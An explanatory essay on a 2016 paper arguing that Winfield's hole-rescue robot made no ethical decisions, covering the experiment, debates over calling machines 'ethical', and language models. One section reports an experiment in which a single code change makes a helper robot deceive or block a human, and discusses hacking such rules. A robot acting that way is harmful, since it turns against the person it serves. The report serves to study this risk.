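# Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky's "This 'Ethical Trap' Is for Roboticists, Not Robots": when may a machine be said to make ethical decisions?

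## What is the paper about, and which experiment prompted it?

*This “Ethical Trap” is for Roboticists, Not Robots* is about the words researchers use for their machines. Its authors are Keith W. Miller of the University of Missouri–St. Louis, Marty J. Wolf of Bemidji State University and Frances Grodzinsky of Sacred Heart University. The journal *Science and Engineering Ethics* published the paper online on 26 April 2016 and in print in April 2017 (volume 23, pages 389–401).

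Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky ask when a researcher is justified in describing an artificial agent as making ethical decisions. An artificial agent is a program or robot that selects its actions without step-by-step human direction. They accept the word "decision", since a computing system plainly picks one option out of several, but they doubt the word "ethical". They hold that an ethical decision has to be part of a process through which the agent develops ethical expertise, or skill in ethical judgement. They apply this test to the publicity around one experiment, in which a robot tried to keep stand-ins for humans from falling into a hole, and conclude that any suggestion that the robot was making ethical decisions was misleading.

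### Machine ethics and Moor's four kinds of agent

The experiment belongs to machine ethics, the field that tries to build machines whose own behaviour follows ethical considerations. Alan Winfield, the roboticist who led the experiment, separates this field from robot ethics, which concerns the conduct of people. He writes in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (2025), "Robot ethics are ethics for humans. Machine ethics are ethics for robots."

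People who argue about whether a machine should be called "ethical" often use a classification that the philosopher James Moor published in 2006 and restated for a general audience in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009). An ethical impact agent is one whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. The robotic camel jockeys of Qatar are an example, because they reduced the need to exploit children as riders. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations, typically safety or security, built into its design, as in an aircraft with a device that warns the pilot that the ground is near. An explicit ethical agent processes ethical information about a variety of situations and works out what to do, even when principles conflict. Moor considered sophisticated machines of this kind still science fiction, and his example was Isaac Asimov's robots, which consult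 three laws before they act. The survey *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a more modest example, a machine that uses formal methods to estimate utility. A full ethical agent makes ethical judgements, can generally justify them, and has consciousness, intentionality and free will; the standard example is a normal adult human.

Moor described explicit agents as acting *from* ethics, not merely *according to* it. Most people would say that a robot that prevents a fall by driving into someone's path has acted according to ethics. Whether it has acted from ethics depends on what goes on inside it. Winfield later classed his own robot as an explicit agent, so the details of its mechanism matter.

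### A simulator inside a robot

Winfield started from the example of a passer-by who rescues someone about to walk into a hole in the pavement because they aren't looking where they are going. The passer-by needs not only good will but also the ability to predict where the other person's steps will lead. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) set out to give a robot that predictive ability with a "consequence engine", a simulator that runs as part of the robot's control system and predicts the results of its possible next actions.

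The engine starts with the current positions of the robot and anything else that moves. It simulates the robot's candidate actions one at a time and predicts the results for the robot and the others. An evaluator then scores each predicted result for danger. A last layer, which the team named the safety/ethical logic, filters the actions by those scores and passes the result to the robot's ordinary controller. The controller can work without the engine, which runs in parallel and changes the controller's choice of action only when necessary.

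For the trials the team used small wheeled robots called e-pucks. One, named A after Asimov, had the consequence engine. Another, named H, stood in for a human. The hole was virtual, a 60 by 60 cm square of floor in an arena of 220 by 180 cm. A received the hole's position as data. H had neither this data nor a consequence engine, so it drove straight for the hole, using infrared sensors to steer around obstacles. A could therefore rescue H by getting in its way, because H would turn aside to avoid A.

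An overhead motion-tracking system supplied the robots' positions, and a laptop that communicated with A over WiFi ran the simulator and selected the actions. The simulator ran at about 600 times real time and the engine refreshed every half second, so each cycle allowed about 300 seconds of simulated time. Each prediction covered ten seconds, so the engine could test about 30 actions per cycle.

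### One decision, worked through

In *Ethics for Autonomous Robots* (2015), slides for a robotics workshop in Vienna, the same team gave a numerical example of a single decision. A robot and a human are both approaching a hole, and the robot has four possible next actions. The team rated danger from 0 (completely safe) to 10 (very dangerous), with a low-speed collision at 4.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted result |
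|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The human falls in, the robot steers clear |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The two bump into each other at low speed |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The human falls in, the robot stays out of danger |

If every action leaves the human equally safe, the robot takes one that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action with the least unsafe outcome for the human. Here the human's danger scores are 10, 10, 4 and 10, so the robot takes the action that scores 4, which is to go ahead right and collide with the human. If it had minimised only its own danger, it would have turned left or stood still. Winfield and colleagues remarked on how well this rule matched Asimov's first law, under which a robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm.

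Once the second branch applies, the robot's own score doesn't affect the choice. Winfield has since described the winning action as the one with the lowest combined values. The sums in this example (10, 20, 8 and 10) give the same choice, but they wouldn't always. If blocking the human carried a danger of 10 for the robot and still 4 for the human, the sum would be 14. A robot that minimised the total would then stand still and let the human fall, whereas the published rule would have it block her however great the danger to itself. The rule also has an odd result if no action could reach the human in time. Her score would be 10 in every row, so she would count as "equally safe" whatever the robot did, and the robot would protect itself.

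In the e-puck experiments, A chose among about 30 points on a grid around the hole and the goal, rather than from a table of four rows. It scored the points with potential functions, which assign each point a value according to how attractive it is as a destination. One function drew A towards its goal. A second, stronger function drew it towards any robot that the simulation showed to be in danger, and was otherwise zero. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, describe the outcome as a weighted sum and explain that suitable weights can reproduce the simple rule's veto, by which an action that is bad for the human loses however good it is otherwise. The priority of human over robot in the experiments therefore depended on the size of some weights. This makes it harder to say that the robot weighed an ethical consideration, but it does not settle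 the matter, since any ethical principle in a computer has to take some numerical or symbolic form.

### What happened in the trials

In the first trial, A was alone. The team placed A's goal so that the direct route ran through the hole, and A avoided the hole every time. In the second trial, H joined it. A set off for its goal, turned aside when the engine predicted that H would fall, deflected H, and went back to its route. A succeeded in every run. In practice, the score of 4 for a collision applied to near misses, because H swerved before they could collide.

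The third trial, which made the experiment famous, was something of an afterthought. In a blog post also titled *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield (2014) recalled that the team had begun to write up the work and felt that it needed more than "we built it and it works just fine". So they added a second proxy human, H2, and started H and H2 towards the hole from equal distances. Over 33 runs, A saved one of the two 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times (about 42% of runs).

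The 14 failures are the interesting ones, because A had time to save one proxy human. On the videos, the team saw A start towards one, turn towards the other, and run out of time to save either. Winfield called this dithering. He explained to Create Digital, an Australian engineering magazine, that A recalculated the consequences of its 30-odd actions from scratch every half second, so it could reverse its decision each time. It kept no record even of a rescue already under way. The rule didn't help either, because it mentions a single human and contains no instruction for comparing two. If the scores from the slides applied to two humans, a move towards H would give 4 for H and 10 for H2, and a move towards H2 would give the reverse.

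A's successes in this trial came from noise. The robots never started from exactly the same spots or at exactly the same moment, so the engine sometimes detected danger to one proxy human first, and A reached that one. The situation was then the same as in the second trial, and three times A had enough time left to save the other proxy human as well.

The abstract of Miller and colleagues' paper mistakenly refers to a "simulated robot" that tried to safeguard simulated humans. Robots stood in for the humans, and the hole was simulated too, but the rescuer was a physical robot on a physical floor. The difference doesn't seem to affect the paper's argument about ethical decisions, but it does affect the results, because physical irregularities broke the tie between H and H2. A noiseless simulation of the same symmetrical set-up would have had no such irregularities.

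### The rule that the team left out

A simple way to stop the dithering would be for the robot to remember its first choice and stick to it. In their slides, Winfield and colleagues judged this "just as bad", a move "from indecision to uni-decision". A reader of Winfield's blog pointed out that Asimov had anticipated the problem in *The Robots of Dawn*, where a robot that finds two harms exactly equal picks one course at random and keeps to it.

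Either remedy would stop the dithering without giving any reason to prefer H to H2. A rule about whom to save would have to supply such a reason, and the team deliberately wrote no such rule. In the 2014 paper, Winfield and colleagues say that such a rule "should be determined on ethical rather than engineering grounds", and that roboticists and ethicists will need to work together to design ethical robots, if such robots prove practical. Winfield also explained on his blog that the team wanted to test the robot on a balanced dilemma, and a priority rule would have removed the balance.

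Leaving the rule out did not make the outcome impartial, as a later reconstruction illustrates. Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the scenario in software on a five-by-five grid, with a precedence order that covered humans and robots as types but did not rank one human above the other. The first human never fell into the hole, but the second sometimes did because of the layout. The robot always moved first to the same far corner, the safe square nearest its goal, and when both humans were in danger, the hole then lay between the robot and the second human.

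### From caveat to headline

The team was only partly careful about the word "ethical". In the 2014 paper, they wrote that apparently implementing part of Asimov's laws does not make a robot "ethical in any formal sense", meaning a sense that an ethicist might accept, and Winfield repeated the caveat on his blog. But they titled the paper *Towards an Ethical Robot* and called the machine "minimally ethical" in its conclusion, and Winfield's blog post raised the possibility that this was the first experimental test of a robot facing an ethical dilemma.

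In September 2014 the magazine New Scientist reported the work under the headline "Ethical trap: robot paralysed by choice of who to save", which omitted the caveat. "Paralysed" was also the wrong word, because the robot kept changing direction. "Choice of who to save" suggests that the robot deliberated about H and H2, which its controller was not designed to do. Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky's title responds to this headline by moving the trap from the robot to the roboticists. Their references include a web search for the definition of "trap".

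Winfield wrote of A in his blog post that "it changes its mind". When a commenter objected that there was no mind to be made up, he agreed that he had used too much "anthropomorphic licence", but maintained that the robot did change its decision. An interviewer for the electronics magazine Elektor later asked him whether a robot that makes no moral judgements of its own can be called ethical. Winfield replied that being programmed to behave ethically "does not mean you are not ethical". He added that adult humans can choose whether to behave ethically, but his robots cannot, because they are "hard-wired to behave in the way they do". He was therefore willing to call the robot's behaviour ethical, but denied that the robot had the kind of choice the headline had attributed to it.

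## Why did the authors deny that the robot made ethical decisions, and does the argument hold?

The case against the robot turns on what it could do after a decision, rather than on how it reached one. Miller and colleagues give the main premises and the conclusion in their abstract. The computer scientist Amanda Sharkey (2017), in *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, quotes the conditions that connect them. Put in order, the argument runs like this:

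1. A computing system makes decisions, because it chooses between options.
2. An ethical decision differs in kind from other decisions. It has to be part of a process through which the agent develops ethical expertise.
3. An agent can develop ethical expertise only if it is open to self-doubt. For a machine, this means at least that it can reconsider a decision after making it, so as to decide better in future.
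4. Winfield's robot could not do this. It kept no record of its decisions and their outcomes, and it could not change its own program.
5. The robot's choices were therefore not ethical decisions.
6. Anyone who suggests that they were is misleading the audience.

The robot's turning from H to H2 and back may look like reconsidering, but it is not a counterexample, because the robot never compared a new choice with an old one. Every half second it scored the positions at that moment. If both proxy humans fell into the hole, that result did not change the program, so the robot began its thirty-third run with the same software as its first. The doubtful parts of the argument are the link between ethical decisions and expertise, and the last step, from "not ethical decisions" to "misleading".

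### Ethical expertise, from Plato to a robot

Miller and colleagues call the self-doubt they have in mind an "elenchus experience", a term from Reed's *Euthyphro's Elenchus Experience* (2012). An elenchus is a cross-examination like those Socrates conducts in Plato's early dialogues. He asks someone who claims to know about a virtue to define it, then finds fault with each definition. In the *Euthyphro*, the man he questions is about to prosecute his own father for letting a hired labourer, who had killed a slave, die of neglect. Euthyphro is certain that the prosecution is pious. He defines piety first as what he is doing now, then as what the gods love, then as what all the gods love. After several more attempts he is almost back where he started, and the conversation ends without any sign that he has reconsidered.

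Reed uses the dialogue to correct a theory of Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who held that ethical skill grows the same way as skill at driving or chess. A learner passes through five stages, from novice to expert, and the expert responds to familiar situations by intuition, without consulting rules. In a difficult case, the expert studies the situation until one decision seems obvious. Reed accepts most of this but thinks it does not fully account for ethics. Someone who has hurt a friend's feelings without knowing how has reason to doubt herself, whereas a driver who nearly comes off the road in bad weather has reason to doubt her driving. Following the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, Reed holds that other people call us into question merely by living from a view of the world that is not ours, and that the ethical expert is willing to be called into question whenever a situation requires it.

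A robot has no obvious equivalent, and in Sharkey's account of the paper, a machine's elenchus experience need not be the same as a human's. Instead, the machine must be able to sense some aspects of the outside world, score how acceptable the current situation is using a formula called a "function of merit", and reprogram itself to perform better in future situations.

Winfield's robot came closer to meeting the paper's conditions than the verdict suggests. It received the positions of everything that moved in the arena, though mostly from an overhead tracking system. It scored the danger of situations its simulator predicted, but never of the one it actually brought about. Scoring the real outcome with the same formula would have been a small addition. The robot had no capacity to reprogram itself, however, so the argument depends almost entirely on that condition.

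The conditions leave out what separates ethics from other skills in Reed's account. He grants that "involved self-criticism is part of learning to do anything well". A chess program that reads the board, scores positions and adjusts itself after each lost game has all three capacities, but nobody supposes that it acquires ethical expertise this way. Reed also doubts that definitions are of much use in ethics, which makes his article an odd source for a checklist for the elenchus experience. In his reading, Euthyphro needs the willingness to let someone refute him more than he needs a better definition of piety.

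The best reply is that Miller and colleagues gave necessary conditions for making ethical decisions, not sufficient ones. The chess program is then not a counterexample, and Winfield's robot is ruled out because it fails one condition, whatever the others are. But the whole argument then depends on the claim that learning is necessary, and some people seem to make ethical decisions without learning anything from them.

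### The person who learns nothing

If an ethical decision must actually contribute to the agent's development, a man who hands in a lost wallet because his mother taught him to, gives it no further thought and is no wiser afterwards has not made one. Most people would say he has, if only a small one. Euthyphro is a more awkward example, because he comes from the source of the criterion. His decision to prosecute his father is plainly an ethical one, whether right or wrong, but he shows no self-doubt about it, so it would not count either.

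Miller and colleagues could answer that the decision only has to belong to an agent who can learn from it. The conditions Sharkey quotes fit this reading, since they concern capacities, and Reed leaves open whether Euthyphro will question himself later. Unlike the robot, the man with the wallet could have wondered afterwards whether he had done the right thing.

This is the more charitable reading, but it distinguishes ethical decisions from others by whether the agent can later learn from them, and some people can't. A man whose brain injury prevents him from forming new memories might give up his seat on a bus to a passenger on crutches, but he can't keep a record of the decision or improve by it. One could still call his decision ethical because of the expertise he developed before the injury. But then the same reasoning would apply to a robot that had learned in a laboratory and afterwards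 ran on fixed software.

A test based on reasons works better for both men. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018) treats something as an agent if one can explain its behaviour by reasons that it can itself give. The example is a robot that explains that a mechanic has advised it to stay away from water until it gets a rustproof coating. Such an agent may sometimes follow a preprogrammed sequence, as a person may act from habit. Whether its behaviour is ethical depends on its reasons. The man with the wallet and the man on the bus can both say why they acted, but Winfield's robot could not, as Sharkey also points out.

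So one can reach the authors' verdict on this robot without making learning a condition. But the reasons test has a weakness too. A programmer could easily have made the robot print "I moved because H was in danger", and the test's defenders would then have to explain why a printed score is not a reason.

### The robot with a priority rule

If Winfield's team had given the robot a rule for two humans, such as going first to whoever is nearer the hole, it would largely have stopped dithering, and more proxy humans would probably have survived. By the authors' criterion, the robot still wouldn't have been making ethical decisions, because it couldn't revise the rule. One might object that this criterion ignores ethics altogether, since it puts a robot that always turns left in the same category as one whose makers spent a year consulting ethicists and the public before programming it to put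 children first.

Here the criterion seems to give the right answer. The people who held the consultation made the ethical decision, and the robot carries it out. The three authors had reached a similar result years earlier by another route. The philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders had argued that computers are, or may soon be, moral agents when viewed at a suitable "level of abstraction". In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008) applied the same method and distinguished the user's view of a machine from the designer's. They imagined an artificial agent controlled by a table. If the agent cannot modify the table, they argued, it differs from a human being in a way that is visible from the designer's view but not from the user's. They concluded that such an agent is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible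 for its behaviour.

The distinction fits the experiment well. People who watched the videos had the user's view and saw a robot that seemed unable to decide. The programmers had the designer's view and saw two scores that kept changing places. A priority rule would make the robot look more decisive to users, but designers would see one more line in the table.

### The robot that revises its rule

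A robot that learns from its failures is a harder case for the authors. Suppose that after each run the robot checks whether any proxy humans have fallen in and, if so, lengthens the time for which it keeps to its first choice. After a few dozen runs it no longer dithers, and it saves at least one proxy human almost every time. It senses, scores outcomes and reprograms itself, but it has learned only how long to keep to a choice. If a programmer reversed the sign of the function of merit, the same procedure would produce a robot that got steadily better at letting people fall.

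Miller and colleagues can again reply that their conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and that the expertise has to be *ethical* expertise. But this leaves open what makes expertise ethical. Reed's article suggests that the agent must be able to doubt its standard, as well as its performance by that standard. A robot that could do this might conclude, after a bad run, that it had been wrong to treat a collision as a minor harm. Neither the goalkeeper robot nor its malicious twin could reach that conclusion.

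But a program that rewrites its own standard needs a further standard to tell improvement from corruption, and presumably its designers would have to supply that one too. People face a version of the same regress. For Reed, the challenge comes from the other person, and no rule can settle it in advance. It is not clear what would make a machine open to such a challenge. The three conditions do not help answer this, so the criterion is much better at ruling out simple robots than at judging sophisticated ones.

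Even if a learning robot did pass, its makers would still be responsible. Grodzinsky and colleagues considered an agent that learns, has a fully modifiable table, and meets all of Floridi and Sanders's conditions for moral agency. They concluded that its designer "retains strong moral responsibility".

### Whose decision was it, then?

The abstract supports the claim that Winfield's robot made no ethical decisions, but not the broader claim that no machine could ever make one. The three conditions suggest that a machine could, since there would be little sense in listing what a machine needs if none could ever have it. The abstract also doesn't state that the relevant choices were really the designers', though the title hints at this and the authors' other work supports it.

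The claim is mostly true of the experiment. Winfield's team chose the danger scores and the weights, and chose to leave out a rule for two humans. But nobody chose H over H2 on any particular run, because small irregularities in the starting positions determined the outcome. So even if the robot didn't decide, it doesn't follow that a person did. The designers did decide to leave the outcome to chance, and they can be held responsible for that.

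The wish to keep people answerable goes back at least to Johnson and Miller's *Un-making artificial moral agents* (2008). As Sharkey summarises them, they divided scholars who debate machine morality into two camps. Computational modellers want to establish that computational modelling is valid, and they think that giving computers the status of moral agents would help. Scholars who study computers in society consider that status dangerous because it distances developers, owners and users from responsibility for what they build and deploy. Deborah Johnson had earlier given the example of a landmine, which goes off far from the people who made and laid it. They are responsible for the explosion, and they would still be responsible if the mine could assess its surroundings before detonating.

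Johnson and Miller also held that there is "no truth to be uncovered" about whether computers are moral agents, and no test that a system could pass by meeting a set of criteria. Eight years later, Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky published a set of criteria for ethical decisions. The two positions are compatible if the later one is a recommendation that researchers reserve the phrase "ethical decision" for agents that can learn from what they do, because looser use does harm. A recommendation can still be sound despite a few awkward cases like the man on the bus. But the abstract presents the difference between ethical and other decisions as a qualitative one that philosophers have already described, and counterexamples are a much bigger problem for that kind of claim.

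The responsibility of designers also does not show that a machine could never be responsible. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä have argued that artificial agents cannot be responsible because somebody designed them, which makes them like manipulated humans who are not meaningfully in control of their actions. Gudmunsen (2025) uses the mainstream theories of responsibility to reject this argument in *Designing responsible agents*. Several parties can be responsible at once. Miller led a collective effort to write rules for computing artefacts, under which the people who design, develop and deploy them share responsibility. *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents*, which describes these rules, adds that releasing learning agents for which no human can fairly answer would itself be a human decision.

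Winfield would accept most of this. In a post on the robotics website Robohub, *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*, he wrote that humans must always be responsible for robots' good behaviour, whether or not the robots have explicit ethical behaviours. In 2025 he called robot ethics, meaning the ethics of the people involved, a much more pressing concern than machine ethics. His disagreement with his critics is therefore more about what to call the robot than about who is responsible for it.

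### Who is in the trap?

The trap in the title seems to be the temptation to describe a machine in words that its mechanism doesn't justify. A robot can't fall into it because it doesn't describe anything. Miller and colleagues thought that calling such behaviour ethical decision-making was "more likely to confuse than educate". In the passages that Sharkey quotes, they ask researchers to make their descriptions "as simple as possible, making as few assumptions as possible" about what the agent can do. For Winfield's second trial, such a description might be: "The simulator predicted that H would enter the marked square, and the robot drove into H's path." That sentence omits nothing of scientific interest. Sharkey goes further, suggesting that the work is better described as addressing safety and putting even the robot's "decisions" in quotation marks.

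It is not clear that the word "ethical" misleads anyone. A writer for The Ethics Blog (2020), a research-ethics blog at Uppsala University, points out that we talk about ethical funds without confusion, and suggests that we can talk about ethical robot cars in the same way. Winfield's own use of the word is sometimes just as relaxed. On Robohub, he used Moor's classification to call the blunt plastic knife that comes with airline food an implicit ethical agent, because its design reduces the potential for misuse. In the same post, he wrote that no machine is at present a full ethical agent.

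Calling a fund or a plastic knife "ethical" is harmless because no one pictures it agonising over what to do. But a robot that veers between two figures until both are lost looks like a person in distress, and a reader who sees "ethical" beside "dilemma" and "choice" will probably assume that something inside the machine corresponds to those words. This supports the authors' complaint about the publicity for this experiment, but not a general ban on the word "ethical".

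The team and the press share the blame for that publicity. According to Sharkey, the authors objected both to the team's use of "ethical" and to the report in New Scientist. The magazine left out the team's caveat, but the team chose the word "ethical". Researchers can't write the headlines, but they write their papers' titles, and a title usually reaches more readers than a caveat in the body. On balance the authors were right to address the roboticists, who were in the best position to prevent the misunderstanding, even though the press produced the worst wording.

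Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky were not accusing Winfield's team of dishonesty. The team published the robot's failures and explained their cause. But the three had a long-standing interest in how people come to trust machines. In *Developing Automated Deceptions and the Impact on Trust*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2014) had asked when a developer may build deception into a computer artefact, and whether the trust that comes from technological "enchantment" is warranted. An innocent description can also produce unwarranted trust. Someone who believed that Winfield's robot could weigh one life against another might rely on it to protect two people at once, the one situation in the trials for which it had no instructions.

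## How do machine ethicists and their critics use the word "ethical" for machines?

Winfield defended a limited use of "ethical" in *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), a Robohub post published five months before Miller and colleagues' paper. He answered the question in the title with "not very". To defend the word, he relied on the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, who had read his team's paper. She pointed out that any plausible moral theory gives some weight to an action's consequences, even if other things matter too. The team could therefore say that the robot was "capable of attending to one kind of moral consideration". She distinguished this from the much stronger claim that the robot could choose the right action all things considered.

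Winfield then asked how close the robot came to moral agency, and called it an "ethical zombie". In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary being that behaves like a person but has no experiences. Winfield meant that the robot cannot choose how to behave, because its harm-minimising rules compel it, and that it cannot justify a decision afterwards. He still placed it among Moor's explicit ethical agents, because he thought it reasoned about ethics when it simulated its possible actions, evaluated their consequences and used rules to choose between them. He thought a "huge gulf" separated such machines from full ethical agents, which would need something close to human intelligence.

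Winfield and his critics hardly disagreed about the facts. Both accepted that the robot could not change its own rules, but Winfield concluded only that it was not a full ethical agent.

### "Ethical" or only "safe"?

Sharkey applied Moor's classification to the same robot and got a different result. She allowed that it might be called an explicit agent, but thought it closer to an implicit one, like a cash machine that pays out the right amount, because the robot deals with only one kind of situation and can't justify what it does. She cites a 2007 text in which Moor expected an explicit agent to handle a variety of situations and justify its decisions persuasively. Winfield had summarised the category more loosely, as machines that can reason about ethics, and required justification only of full agents. He admits that the robot can't justify its decisions, which counts against classifying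 it as an explicit agent on Moor's stricter wording.

Sharkey also argues that a situation calls for moral competence only if the right answer is ambiguous and depends on understanding the people involved. The amount a cash machine should pay out is not ambiguous, and keeping someone out of a hole requires understanding physical surroundings. She would rename other projects too. Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, two founders of machine ethics, built a system that decides whether to remind a patient to take medicine, and Sharkey would call this work on patient reminders. By her test, Winfield's third trial comes closest to a moral situation, since the choice between H and H2 has no single correct answer.

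Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) took up the complaint in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, published in the same journal as Miller and colleagues' paper. They demanded that machine ethicists explain what makes their machines moral beyond being safe, or stop using the word. Lawnmowers have guards and lift doors have sensors, but nobody calls either moral. They also argued that a machine doesn't need ethics just because it works somewhere that ethics matters. A therapy dog in a care home works among vulnerable people, and its trainers make sure that it is reliable, but nobody expects it to reason about right and wrong. They called for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

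These critics cite Miller and colleagues twice. One citation, next to a mention of Sharkey, supports the view that responsible development requires careful terminology and careful representation in the media. The other supports the point that one often needs to know the context to tell which action is right. Their example is a car that detects alcohol on a woman's breath and won't start, when she is fleeing a violent partner. Neither citation mentions ethical expertise or self-doubt, and Sharkey's argument for "safe" depends on ambiguity and social understanding rather than on learning. They could therefore accept the paper's advice about language even if its criterion failed.

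### The machine ethicists' reply

*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects separate signed replies to this critique from eight machine ethicists and commentators, including Winfield and the Andersons, who often disagree with one another. Fabio Fossa, who studies how people think and talk about artificial agents, gives the best answer to the proposal to say "safe" instead. He imagines a patient whose illness has weakened her body but not her judgement, and who decides to stop eating. A robot carer that keeps feeding her without hurting her is safe, but it may be wronging her. "Safe" doesn't cover that complaint, so Fossa keeps the word "moral". He would rather drop "agent", which encourages people to imagine something human, and suggests "morally sensitive autonomous executers of functions".

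Fossa's example shows that the safe action and the ethical action can differ, but they were the same in Winfield's arena, where the danger was falling into the hole or bumping into another robot. One can therefore accept Fossa's argument and still agree with Sharkey about Winfield's robot.

The Andersons are content to say that a machine makes ethical decisions, but they don't think that it makes them as humans do or that anyone can hold it morally responsible. They consider this an advantage, because they "ultimately want to put the blame" for a machine's unethical behaviour on the people who designed and built it. They would also keep machines from acting alone where there is no consensus about the right action. If they are right, one can call a machine ethical without excusing its makers, and the fear that Johnson and Miller attributed to scholars of computers in society is exaggerated.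 But that fear was about what other people understand by the word, not what the Andersons mean by it, and only a study of readers could settle that.

Winfield's argument seems to weaken his case more than it helps. He rejected the claim that such robots are merely safe. Someone who stops a child from walking into a hole keeps her safe, he wrote, but the intention behind the act also makes it ethical. He then granted that robots have no intentions, but said that their designers do and that the robot is "an instantiation of those good intentions". But the designer of a blunt plastic knife may have good intentions too, and Winfield had classed the knife as an implicit agent. If the designers' intention makes the act ethical, it is hard to see what the robot contributes.

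Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, give a fuller defence of artificial moral agents, a term they reserve for machines that represent ethical considerations and can apply them to new situations. Some object that nobody can define ethics for a computer. Formosa and Ryan reply that people also struggle to write down how to play Go expertly, yet machines became experts at it. They conclude that there are strong reasons to keep developing such agents responsibly, and that the debate should be about which kinds suit which contexts and purposes. They count a neural network trained on ethical examples as a potential explicit agent because it can adjust its behaviour to unfamiliar cases. This standard is less demanding than the expertise criterion, since a network can make such adjustments without ever revising itself after a mistake.

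### One line of code

By the time of the 2019 exchange, Winfield had come to doubt that anyone should put ethical robots to practical use, because of an experiment that Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) describe in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*. They imagined someone playing a shell game against a swindler, with the help of a robot that can see which cup hides the ball. In the laboratory, two Nao robots played the person and the helper, and two marked positions on the floor replaced the cups. Only the helper received the correct answer at the start of each trial. The robot playing the person set off towards one of the two positions.

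About once a second, the helper's program predicted the results of five actions: going to the left position, going to the right one, pointing to the left, pointing to the right, and doing nothing. It assumed that the proxy human would go wherever the helper pointed. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) give the scoring formula in an earlier version of the paper. For each robot, the program calculated

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

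where d is the robot's predicted final distance from the wrong position. The score is about 0.08 for a robot that ends up at the wrong position and almost 1 for a robot that ends up a metre away from it. The program favoured the action with the highest value, and the experimenters changed a single line to alter how it calculated that value.

| Version | Value to maximise | Proxy human heads for the correct position | Proxy human heads for the wrong position |
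|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | The human's q | Helper does nothing | Helper points to the correct position, and the human switches |
| Competitive | The helper's own q | Helper goes there itself and blocks the human | Helper goes to the correct position and lets the human lose |
| Aggressive | Minus the human's q | Helper points to the wrong position, and the human switches | Helper does nothing |

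This result weakens Winfield's 2015 argument that his earlier robot was an explicit ethical agent because it could predict and evaluate consequences. All three versions of the helper can do that, and the aggressive one takes the human's losses into account as closely as the helpful one does. This ability may justify the word "explicit", but not "ethical" in the sense of good. Reilly-Cooper's endorsement has the same limit, since a robot can attend to a moral consideration and act against it.

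In 2016 Vanderelst and Winfield still advocated ethical robots, provided that laws and regulators prevented misuse. In 2018 they described three dangers: a manufacturer might secretly build in behaviour that exploits customers, a user or technician might choose bad settings, and a hacker might corrupt the rules of a whole fleet of driverless cars. They considered hacking the most serious danger because an explicitly ethical robot's behaviour depends on a few rules. Winfield wrote on Robohub that two years earlier he had thought the benefits outweighed the risks, but that he was now "not so sure."

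The experiment shows that someone who already has the code can corrupt the robot with a small change. It does not show that robots with ethical rules are easier to turn into weapons than other robots, because the team did not try to corrupt a robot without such rules. Winfield changed his mind about whether to use such robots, but he kept the word "ethical" and in 2019 still referred to a handful of laboratory prototypes as explicit ethical agents.

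### Would a language model pass?

Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky did not apply their criterion to language models, which are programs that learn from text to produce more of it. No single line of a language model's code contains its ethics. The criterion is worth applying to these models because at least one developer now writes about its model's ethics far more ambitiously than Winfield wrote about his robot.

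Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character the company wants its model Claude to have. Anthropic generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules, and by good values it means "genuine care and ethical motivation" together with the practical wisdom to apply them. It wants Claude to find the best action even in situations that rules don't anticipate. In a passage that the blogger Zvi quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Anthropic says it is less interested in Claude's ethical theorising than in its ethical practice, and hopes Claude will be a "practically skillful ethical agent". Such an agent resembles the Dreyfus brothers' expert, who no longer needs to consult the rules.

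This would break most of Miller and colleagues' advice if it were a description of a machine. But Anthropic is mainly describing a goal, and in the same passage it admits to worrying that it will fail to give Claude good enough values. Unlike a research paper, the constitution is also partly training material, written on the theory that a model needs to understand the reasons for the behaviour the company wants. Miller and colleagues could assume that describing Winfield's robot more plainly would leave it unchanged, but if Anthropic's theory is right, a constitution without ethical vocabulary might produce a different model. The advice still applies to what a company tells the public about its finished product.

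Sharkey's preferred word, "safe", doesn't fit well here either. Someone might ask a language model whether to tell a dying relative the truth, or whether to report a colleague who is also a friend. These questions are plainly ethical, and they meet Sharkey's test for a moral situation because they are ambiguous and depend on the people involved. Whether the model makes an ethical decision when it answers is a separate question, on which Miller and colleagues' three conditions give a mixed result.

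A model receives text, and often images and search results, which is probably enough to count as sensing some aspects of the outside world. It has a function of merit during training, when developers score its answers and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the scores. In ordinary use it need not calculate any such score, though it can assess its own answer in writing. It usually fails the condition about reprogramming itself. It can withdraw a judgement when a user objects, which looks more like an elenchus than anything Winfield's robot did, but the next conversation starts from the same parameters. Some products save notes between conversations, which could supply the record of past decisions that the robot lacked, although it is debatable whether adding a note counts as reprogramming.

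Lasting revision happens mostly in training. If the training procedure counts as part of the agent, then, oddly, a model may come closest to making ethical decisions when it is answering practice questions before its release, and stop when it begins to advise real people. Treating successive versions of a model as a single agent that develops over the years could avoid this result. But then the developer's staff do much of the reconsidering, and it is hard to say whose expertise is growing.

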